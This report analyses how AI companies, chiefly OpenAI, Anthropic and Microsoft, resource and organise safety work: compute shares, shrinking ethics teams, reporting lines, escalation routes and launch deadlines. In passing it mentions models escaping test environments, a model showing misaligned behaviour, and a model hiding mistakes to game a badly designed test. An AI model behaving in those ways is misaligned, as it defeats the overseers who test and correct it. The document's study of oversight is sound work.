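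Anthropic's 6 percent is not comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent because it covers one week, leaves out the compute that serves customers, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. If research took half of all Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total would be 3 percent. Even a small share of a large company's compute can be a lot. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 is almost $10 billion by You's estimate, and 3 percent of that is about $300 million.

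OpenAI's recent figures are little help in judging its pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company will not bill customers for the extra 20 percent of compute that its new monitoring system needs. This figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add only 2 percent to the total. OpenAI has also announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is useful to outside researchers, but it equals 0.15 percent of OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute in 2024, and it doesn't show how much the company spends on safety internally.

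Public financial data does not show how much AI companies spend on safety. Epoch AI divides the spending of three companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Of the three, only Anthropic appears in the cases above, and its numbers come from press reports.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as compute allocation. An assessment from November 2026 shows how much of this work the public might see. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,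 saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and did not audit the 6 percent, which outsiders still cannot check from public information.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a proper check on how a company uses its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the owner and the code or data involved. AI and people would share the work of sorting the jobs into categories. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the result. Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel that carries legal liability,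 such as their financial disclosures, so that executives have a reason to get the numbers right.

The totals would depend heavily on how work is classified. Dean and Larsen count a project as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Under Altman's description of safety efforts across the entire company, much of the same work could count as safety. Two labs with identical logs could therefore report very different shares. Dean and Larsen also think that a company could cheat their basic method, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could detect a large cut in capability research, but the error would exceed the entire safety share in Anthropic's snapshot.

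## Safety and ethics teams shrunk or broken up at Microsoft and OpenAI

Even with plenty of compute, a safety team needs people to design tests, run them and argue about the results. In 2022, Microsoft cut a team that examined its AI products for ethical risks to about seven people, down from a peak of about 30, and it closed the team in 2023. A former employee estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers in 2024. OpenAI also broke up two small teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these groups had the right to stop a release, so shrinking them did not override a safety veto. But a veto would depend on people who do this kind of work, and both companies' rules left managers free to reassign them.

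### How a smaller team changes a review

If a company cuts its review team from 30 people to seven without changing its review rules, the team's output will probably fall by a larger percentage than its headcount. The number of people available for reviews drops from 27 to four if management, training and reporting take up three people's time whatever the team's size. This is a cut of 85 percent, compared with 77 percent for the whole team. Those four can run fewer tests on each product or the same tests on fewer products.

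When a safety team shrinks, its reviewers are likely to stop attending early design meetings first, because missing one breaks no rule. If 40 product teams each hold a weekly meeting that takes a reviewer two hours, including preparation, a team of 30 can cover them all in under three hours per person. A team of seven would need more than 11 hours per person, over a quarter of the working week. Reviewers who skip these meetings don't see a product until it is nearly finished. By then, a change that would have taken an afternoon at the design stage may mean missing the launch date.

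Some knowledge disappears altogether. If two of the 30 reviewers understand how criminals might misuse a voice-imitation tool, and the seven who stay are chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the two remains is 42 percent. If both leave, the team can still complete the review form, but it may not know which tests it has left out.

A reviewer who finds a problem also needs somebody senior to take it to the executives who set the launch date. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had nobody to do this after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

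### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the best evidence on Microsoft, and draws on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. The Ethics and Society team peaked in 2020 at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams apply rules written by a separate Office of Responsible AI. One former employee recalled that colleagues read the office's principles and said they didn't know how to apply them to their work. The team also created rules where none existed, and designed a role-playing game in which product designers imagined the harm their products could do.

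In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told staff that pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company. When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery refused, saying that "the pressures remain the same", but he promised that the team would not go away. He said it was evolving and that more of its work would happen inside the product teams.

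Microsoft transferred most of the people it removed from the team. The remaining staff said they were too few to carry out their plans, and on March 6, 2023, Montgomery's division told them on a video call that it was eliminating the team. The closure was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people across Microsoft, so general cost-cutting may explain it. Cost-cutting explains the October reduction much less well, because Montgomery said on the recording that the reason was speed. Few cases at AI companies have such direct evidence of a manager's motives.

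The team's work on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, suggests that more staff would not have been enough. The team tested the tool, found a problem and suggested remedies in time, but others decided what to do about it. In a 2022 memo, the team reported that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users could buy the originals. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true if Microsoft chose other changes.

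Microsoft answered the wider criticism in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). The company said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and that the number had grown since 2017. It had put former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams and invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The final closure affected seven people. Microsoft argued that a single team could not meet its objectives, and that it had placed responsible AI staff throughout the company, as it had with privacy, security and accessibility.

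Closing the seven-person team cut the number of people Microsoft counted as working on responsible AI by only 2 percent. But 221 of the 350 did not work on it full time, so the total is hard to interpret. If those 221 gave a fifth of their time to responsible AI, Microsoft had the equivalent of about 173 full-time staff. If they gave half, it had about 240. According to Quartz, Microsoft later reported that the total grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that more than half of them worked on it full time, which implies that full-time staff had grown from 129 to at least 200. The center estimated that the whole effort made up no more than about 4 percent of Microsoft's AI workforce.

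Microsoft's claim of growth is therefore probably right, but it does not address the employees' complaint that the company had lost the people who turned its principles into product decisions. None of the published totals separates that work from policy, research or sales support.

### Resignations, transfers and dismissals at OpenAI

At OpenAI in 2024, most of the known losses were resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 were left by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Besides Superalignment's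 two leaders, those who left included cofounder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers.

A fall from 30 to 16 is a loss of 47 percent. Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, so the group shrank from about 4 percent of the staff to about 1 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate is rough. He had left OpenAI four months before he gave it, and he was a critic of the company. Some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and he did not count other staff who worked on the safety of current models. His group probably also overlaps heavily with Superalignment's 25 or so members, so adding the two losses together would count many people twice.

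Resignations don't necessarily mean that managers wanted a smaller safety effort. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. But managers decide whether to replace people who leave, and they influence whether people want to stay. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Hiring figures would help show whether OpenAI tried to rebuild the group.

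The AGI Readiness team ended with a resignation too. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after six years, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. Its economic researchers went to the new chief economist, and some projects went to Mission Alignment. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think the company's leaders would dispute this. He said he was leaving because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, he wanted independence, and he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they should do. Obsolete suspected that he was playing down his frustrations, partly to avoid deterring other safety-minded people from working there, but offered only indirect evidence.

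OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. Altman announced it in September 2024, and OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams by February 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, as quoted by Data Phoenix, though Gizmodo took it for a successor to Superalignment. OpenAI said the members would do similar work elsewhere and attributed the change to routine reorganisation. The team's closure is weak evidence that OpenAI lost any ability to test models, but any AGI Readiness project that moved there in 2024 had to move again within a year and a half.

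In October 2026, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and said his managers told him he was fired for his communication with METR. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

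| Group | Change in staff | How people left | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society, Microsoft | About 30 in 2020, about 7 in October 2022, none from March 2023 | Mostly transfers, then seven layoffs | Advised product teams |
| AGI safety researchers, OpenAI | About 30 to about 16 in 2024 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | Mostly resignations | Research |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Closed in October 2024 | Leader resigned, others transferred | Advised executives and the board |
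| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Seven to none by February 2026 | Transfers | Explained the company's mission |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Three people in October 2026 | Dismissals | Research, model tests and safety cases |

The three dismissed researchers worked closest to release decisions. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and Balesni tested models for misalignment. Senior people in safety or ethics roles also left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam, the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams. These departures could matter more to a reviewer than the loss of seven people from Mission Alignment, because the senior staff could have taken an objection to more senior leaders.

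### What ethics staff told researchers

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked for similar pressures across the technology industry. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at companies that had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics and gave an outside perspective on ethics work. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

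Most interviewees found product teams friendly until ethics advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money for a fairness test or a better dataset, and senior leaders set the launch dates. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, which led to a scramble before the deadline. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem interfered with a launch. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about ethics teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

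Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, and ethical harm is hard to measure that way. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that slowing the product down would cost less money than leaving it alone, but he never saw strong enough evidence. In effect, the company carried on by default unless the ethics staff could prove their case for changing course, using data the company was poorly equipped to collect.

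Reorganisations made this harder because ethics staff relied on personal relationships where they had no authority. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. A reorganisation can do this damage without cutting jobs, because a reviewer who has spent a year learning which engineer will take a warning seriously has to start again.

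Objecting also carried personal risk, since promotions depended on launches and targets. One man left a company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and to have no protection. Others said that the pressure fell more heavily on women and people from minorities. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, researchers whom OpenAI fired, say in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, because nobody knows any longer what is allowed. Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them, vague rules could make people who have done nothing wrong afraid to speak.

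The study cannot establish how often any of this happens. Many people refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or privacy worries, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Most of the interviewees worked on fairness and similar questions, not on catastrophic risks, and the researchers did not count launches. A few interviewees described a better process, in which a mandatory assessment at the start of a project sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. They usually liked it, but most of the others had no such process.

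Newer research mostly supports these findings. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They too lacked authority over products, depended on leaders' support and clashed with product teams over timelines. They did get changes made when they could present a problem as one of legal compliance or product quality. Other problems tended to go unaddressed, so a reviewer would probably struggle to get action on a risk that no law covers and no customer has noticed.

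The most recent evidence is broader and somewhat more favourable. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, with wider use of guidelines and software tools, but that organisations still supported it unevenly. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though most of the studies it covers come from universities. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is a good deal of evidence about how staff experience their jobs but very little about which way of organising them catches more problems.

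### Spreading safety staff across product teams

Interviews by Ali and colleagues partly support Microsoft's defence of its reorganisation. Ethics staff described good experiences when they joined a project early, and a reviewer who sits with the engineers can do so routinely. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, called Preparedness. A central team of seven also cannot examine every product at a company as large as Microsoft.

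The main difficulty is that a reviewer who joins a product team may come to report to a manager who wants the launch and controls the reviewer's pay and promotion. Microsoft also has a network of "Responsible AI Champs" who give advice on top of their full-time jobs. Microsoft says that leaders of engineering and field teams nominate them from their own staff. The champs probably know their products well, but they have little time to investigate and good reason not to annoy the people who nominated them.

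Suppose the understaffed reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped two of the ten objectionable launches out of 100, is a central team. Embedded reviewers informed on 80 percent of launches would stop eight of the ten if they always objected, and they would do better than the central team as long as they spoke up more than a quarter of the time. But if the central team had enough staff to be informed on 60 percent of launches, the embedded reviewers would have to speak up more than three-quarters of the time to do better. Embedding reviewers looks best when compared with a central team that has already lost most of its people, which is a reason to be wary when the managers who made the cuts argue for it.

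The calculation assumes that an embedded reviewer's objection stops the launch, as the central reviewer's does. If the product manager can note the objection and proceed, the embedded reviewer stops only launches that the manager would have stopped anyway.

Product teams may not want the help, either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve one company's templates, checklists and audits. After 15 meetings and working sessions observed in 2023, it concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from the process and resisted it. Embedding reviewers in product teams might reduce that resistance through daily contact, or it might leave a lone reviewer to face it. A director in the study by Ali and colleagues saw no need to consult his company's fairness team, because he believed each product team had its own standards and ethical problems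 "rarely surface", although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

I would favour embedding reviewers in the product team while a safety head outside it keeps control of their pay, promotion and right to object. That keeps most of the knowledge without giving the product manager control over the reviewers, though reviewers who work beside the same engineers for years may still come to share their priorities.

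Better staff data could settle much of the argument. Companies would need to publish how many hours people spend reviewing releases, separately from research, policy and communications, along with the number of releases and who sets the reviewers' pay. If a company's responsible-AI staff grows from 350 to 400 while its launches double, it has 43 percent fewer people per launch. It would also help to know how much time reassigned staff still spend on safety a year later, since they could all keep their jobs and spend all of their time on safety or none.

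Even those numbers would measure only effort. To compare the two arrangements, a company could move reviewers into some product groups a year before others and record when reviewers first saw each product, whether they finished before launch, and what happened to their objections. It should also have outsiders count the serious faults that appeared after release but that a competent review should have caught. Microsoft's argument currently lacks support, but it would gain that support if the groups with embedded reviewers had fewer such faults per launch, with similar products and reviewing hours.

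## OpenAI's move of its safety teams under the head of research in 2026

In March 2026, oversight of OpenAI's safety teams passed from Sam Altman to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In July, the company put a second research executive between Chen and its head of safety. As far as outsiders can tell, neither change took away anyone's formal right to stop a launch. But executives whose main job is to make OpenAI's models more powerful now control the budget, pay and promotions of the people who examine those models for danger.

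### What a reporting line controls

A manager divides money and compute among the teams below. If the safety and research teams have different managers, someone above both has to settle the split, and each side can argue its case. A head of research who manages both can settle it without anyone higher up learning that the safety teams asked for more.

Compute was scarce at OpenAI that March. The Information reported that Altman told staff OpenAI would wind down Sora, a video app that employees had called a drag on the company's computing resources, and that Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment.

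The same boss judges the reviewers' work, which is hard to do fairly. A researcher can point to a better model's test scores, while a good reviewer may have little to point to at the end of the year except delays. Even if the boss never punishes an objection, promoting the quickest and most agreeable reviewers can discourage the others from objecting.

The boss also sets the team's priorities. A safety team could spend a month finding out whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, or teaching the model to stop refusing harmless requests. Both count as safety work, but the second also improves the product.

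A safety reviewer's objections normally reach the CEO through the reviewer's managers. Suppose each manager passes on 70 percent of the warnings they receive. Out of 100 warnings, 70 would reach the CEO through one manager, 49 through two, and about 34 through three. Many of the lost warnings are likely to be weak, and a CEO who received every warning would be overwhelmed. The danger is that a manager holds back a strong warning because acting on it would delay their own project.

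### The chain before and after

Altman said in March that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". Chen took over safety and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which summarises The Information's report.

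The July change came as Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI, which he had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and where he had led safety systems since 2024. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams there, became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

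| Period | Head of safety systems | Immediate boss | Managers between the head of safety and the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | Heidecke | Altman | 0 |
| March to July 2026 | Heidecke | Chen | 1 |
| From July 2026 | Jain | Glaese, who reports to Chen | 2 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that Heidecke reported directly to Altman before March and that Chen reports to Altman, as a chief research officer probably would.

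Altman kept the final decision on launches, but in March he stopped directly supervising the people who know most about the risks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this kind of distance leads a boss with full formal authority to approve whatever reaches him. But a boss with no time can't do much for a safety team either. If data centres were taking up most of Altman's week, Heidecke may have been better off reporting to Chen.

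The changes also affect who settles disputes between teams. The decision usually falls to the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both. Until March, that manager was Altman when safety staff wanted to delay a training run and the researchers did not. It is now Chen, or Glaese if the researchers work for her.

The new reporting chain could plausibly make the safety teams stronger in arguments with the product teams, while making them weaker in arguments with research. Brockman runs the product teams and reports to Altman, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*. Altman therefore still decides between safety and product, but the safety teams may now have Chen, the head of research, arguing on their side. Chen probably has more influence with Altman than a head of safety would.

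That depends on research and product having different goals, and at OpenAI those goals overlap a good deal. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), which announced wider duties for Chen and two other leaders, says that hundreds of millions of people using the company's products helps improve its research. A head of research may therefore want a launch almost as much as the head of product does.

The security teams have had much less attention, though their position looks more awkward. Zeff reported that Brockman would keep leading the product teams and also take on the strategy for reaching customers. If the March arrangement still holds, the teams that protect OpenAI's models report to Brockman, who is also in charge of selling them.

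### Chen's memo on faster training

In his memo, Chen linked the July change to the pace of training and releases. He wrote that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

Better coordination could give a safety team more time to invent new tests. Suppose a lab releases four major models a year and its safety team takes eight weeks to review each one. Reviews fill 32 weeks, leaving 20 for new tests. With six releases, reviews fill 48 weeks and leave only four. If reviewers had been losing two weeks per review waiting for access or repeating work that researchers had already done, integration could cut the six reviews to 36 weeks and leave 16 for new tests. But it can't shorten the tests themselves. For that, the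 team would need more people, more chips or a shorter list of tests, and Zeff's account of the memo mentions no extra people or chips.

Slowing down is another possible remedy, and Chen has more say over the pace of training than almost anyone at OpenAI. In the sentences Zeff quotes, though, the faster pace is a given that the safety organisation has to cope with. A head of safety who thinks the pace is the problem now has to ask the research leadership to slow its own programme. That may be the most important practical effect of the move. If the head of safety decided not to ask, that decision would leave no public trace.

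In a separate statement to Wired, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Gizmodo considered the less generous reading that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster and justifying it afterwards, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this. The timing was unfortunate, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 the same week and said that the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones.

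### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its duties among existing groups, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, described the change as part of a "streamlining process". Altman had also asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

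OpenAI then denied disbanding its preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still existed and that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety", without the word "interim". Engadget apologised for its original story and corrected it to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

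The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, the work continues, with different senior people in charge of different subjects. Those subjects match the three areas of severe risk that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Nobody disputes that Scandinaro no longer leads the team or that the subject leaders report to Jain. TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, although Engadget's original text referred to staff cuts.

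The accounts differ on whether a team remains. Both could be accurate if the "existing teams" in the Financial Times report are inside Jain's organisation. In that case, OpenAI removed one layer of management and kept the rest. The change would be larger if the people who run the tests had moved to groups outside Jain's organisation. A biologist who tests models might then take instructions from a subject leader under Jain while a research manager set the biologist's pay. OpenAI's statement covers the leaders but not who manages the staff below them.

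Losing the head of the team could matter even if everyone else stayed. A model might be fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving AI systems without reaching the danger threshold for either. Two subject leaders could then each report an acceptable result, although a model with both skills might be able to steal computing power and use it to improve itself. Someone has to consider the two results together, which was a natural job for Scandinaro and now falls to Jain, who also runs other safety teams. TNW argued that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI could reasonably answer that Jain holds it, though with less time for it than a dedicated head would have.

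The post had been unstable before that. Obsolete reported that an earlier head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left by April 2025 to become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the title for about six months, which is little time to learn a company's models and win the trust of the people who train them. Scandinaro then moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

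### Integration or independence

OpenAI's argument for integration predates the 2026 changes. When it closed its Superalignment team in 2024, it said it was moving the researchers into its wider research organisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information at the time that separating safety researchers from the others might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set the two groups against each other.

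The technical case for the move is stronger than the one about office relations. Much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data and what the training process rewards. If a model is learning to hide its mistakes because a badly designed test rewards it for appearing to succeed, a safety researcher who sees the test in the second week can have it changed. A reviewer who finds the same behaviour in a finished model has worse options, such as retraining it, adding a filter that may not work, or delaying the launch. Researchers are also more likely to mention surprising results to a colleague than to an inspector. Glaese's background supports the argument too, since she led alignment before she took over the safety teams.

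Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* puts it. This can be true even if Chen and Glaese are careful about safety. Executives responsible for model progress will see the drawbacks of a delay clearly and at once, while the harm it would have prevented is uncertain. The same executives then decide whether the reviewer who asked for the delay showed good judgment.

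Supporters and critics of the move are mostly talking about different problems. Putting safety teams under the head of research helps with faults that researchers can fix during training, because fixing them often improves the model as well. The teams' independence matters when the only good response to a fault is to delay the launch.

Suppose reviewers inside research get 80 percent of fixable problems fixed but win only 20 percent of the delays they request. Independent reviewers see the model later, so they get 50 percent of fixable problems fixed, but they win 60 percent of the delays they request. If 80 of every 100 problems are fixable and the other 20 require a delay, the inside team deals with 68 and the independent team with 52. The inside team deals with more problems whenever more than about 57 percent are fixable. But it fails to get 16 of the 20 delays, while the independent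 team fails to get eight. If those 20 problems include the ones that could kill people, independent review may be much safer, even though it deals with fewer problems in total.

These numbers are invented, and no AI company has published real ones. But they suggest that OpenAI could be right that integration improves its models and still have weakened its ability to stop one.

Jain's position in July shows how a safety head could come under pressure without anyone applying it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke while Jain filled in. An interim head who wants the permanent job has to decide how hard to press an objection against the people who will probably fill it. OpenAI may have made Jain's appointment permanent by August, when it called Jain head of safety, and Jain may also be willing to risk the job. Still, a company that wanted to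 protect the veto would avoid leaving its holder in an interim role while the executives whose work the veto can stop decide whether the holder keeps the job.

The evidence since July is mixed. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, so the new structure did not prevent it from giving up progress for safety. But the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, when the danger was already public. A reporting line should matter most when a tired executive can honestly read the test results either way. Reorganising also takes up attention. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just as those models were escaping their test environments. None of this shows that the change of boss caused any particular failure. Studies of whom bank risk officers report to are better evidence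 on whether reporting lines cause failures, because there are enough banks to compare.

### Routes around the research chain

A reviewer's objection can also go through the Safety Advisory Group, which advises Altman on launches. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that it had consolidated "all governance" of safety under this group. Its chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who left the company in July 2026, according to Axios. If she was still the chair, the group lost its leader the same month that the safety teams got a new boss and Preparedness lost its head. This route lets an objection bypass Chen, but Altman, as CEO, can still overrule the group.

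The only escalation route that does not end with Altman is through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which appears to have survived the changes. In September 2026, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose board the committee belongs to, said that the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company that sells its products. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. This is probably a loose description of the committee's power to delay a release.

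The committee also gained an expert in the subject, Paul Christiano. While at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgments. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the foundation's announcement, he is a full member of its own board but a non-voting observer on the company's.

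Christiano is unlikely to approve decisions out of politeness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but stressed that these were rough statements of belief. He also wrote that developers should slow down as necessary, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In Aghion and Tirole's model, his worry about the risk and his ability to tell a weak test from a strong one would both lead him to check more.

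His expertise can partly make up for managers filtering the information that reaches him. If Glaese or Chen plays down a result, he may notice that an obvious experiment is missing from the report and ask for it. He can also argue for a delay without risking a promotion. But the committee oversees a company that had roughly 4,500 employees in March, and it gets its information largely from the leadership it is meant to check. Nothing in the announcement of his appointment gives the committee control over the reviewers' budget, pay or careers.

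Suppose a model has ten serious problems. Reviewers who are short of compute find five of them, and their managers pass on three. A committee that acts on every problem it hears about can address only those three. If Jain's staff could speak privately to Christiano and Kolter, the committee could address all five that the reviewers found. The other five would remain hidden until somebody paid for more testing, and Chen's organisation now has a large say in whether that happens.

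It is unclear whether Jain or the subject leaders can take an objection to the committee without going through Glaese, Chen or Altman. The committee has also not been very visible. Kolter had made no public comment on OpenAI's recent safety incidents when Christiano joined, and the company did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of them. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could apply that standard to itself by publishing how often it has delayed a release and whether each warning came from executives or reviewers.

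## Launch dates and safety tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, sound and images, after reportedly giving its staff nine days to test it for safety. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at most five weeks before the planned launch, because the model had done badly in safety tests. OpenAI can therefore cancel a launch if the test results are bad enough, but its reviewers can only produce such results if the schedule leaves them time to test.

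### How a fixed date changes the decision

A launch date is easy to move while only a few managers know it, but hard to move once the company has invited journalists to an event, told business customers when the model will arrive, and assigned its engineers and chips to the next project. In the last week before a launch, safety reviewers therefore need stronger evidence to justify a delay than they would have needed a month earlier, and they have less time to find it.

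Suppose, for illustration, that launching a faulty model would do 20 units of harm and that a delay would allow the company to fix the fault. If the delay itself does 2 units of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10 percent. If announcements and promises raise the harm from delay to 10 units, the chance has to be above 50 percent. A reviewer who puts the chance at 30 percent would recommend a delay in the first case and a launch in the second, although the model is equally dangerous in both.

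Delaying a launch after its date is announced often does cause more harm, since customers who planned around the date lose money. But managers choose when to announce, so they partly control how much evidence reviewers will need to justify a delay. A company could limit the harm by announcing the date only after the review, though customers would then get less notice and a competitor might announce first.

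Competition makes it harder for a lab to delay a launch for safety tests, even by a week, because it can't be sure that its rivals will do the same. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that AI companies struggle to make credible commitments about safety or to verify each other's, and that this encourages them to cut corners.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported the nine-day window for testing GPT-4o, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation. The short window was an example of the disputes between safety researchers and the commercial team that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle. Nine days may be enough for a model similar to one the staff have already tested, but too few for a model with new abilities. Testers who found a serious fault on the eighth day would have had one day to reproduce it,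 explain it and persuade somebody to move the launch. Meyer does not say that anyone asked for a delay, so the case is evidence of how much time reviewers had, not of managers overriding a veto.

### How much a team can find in a week

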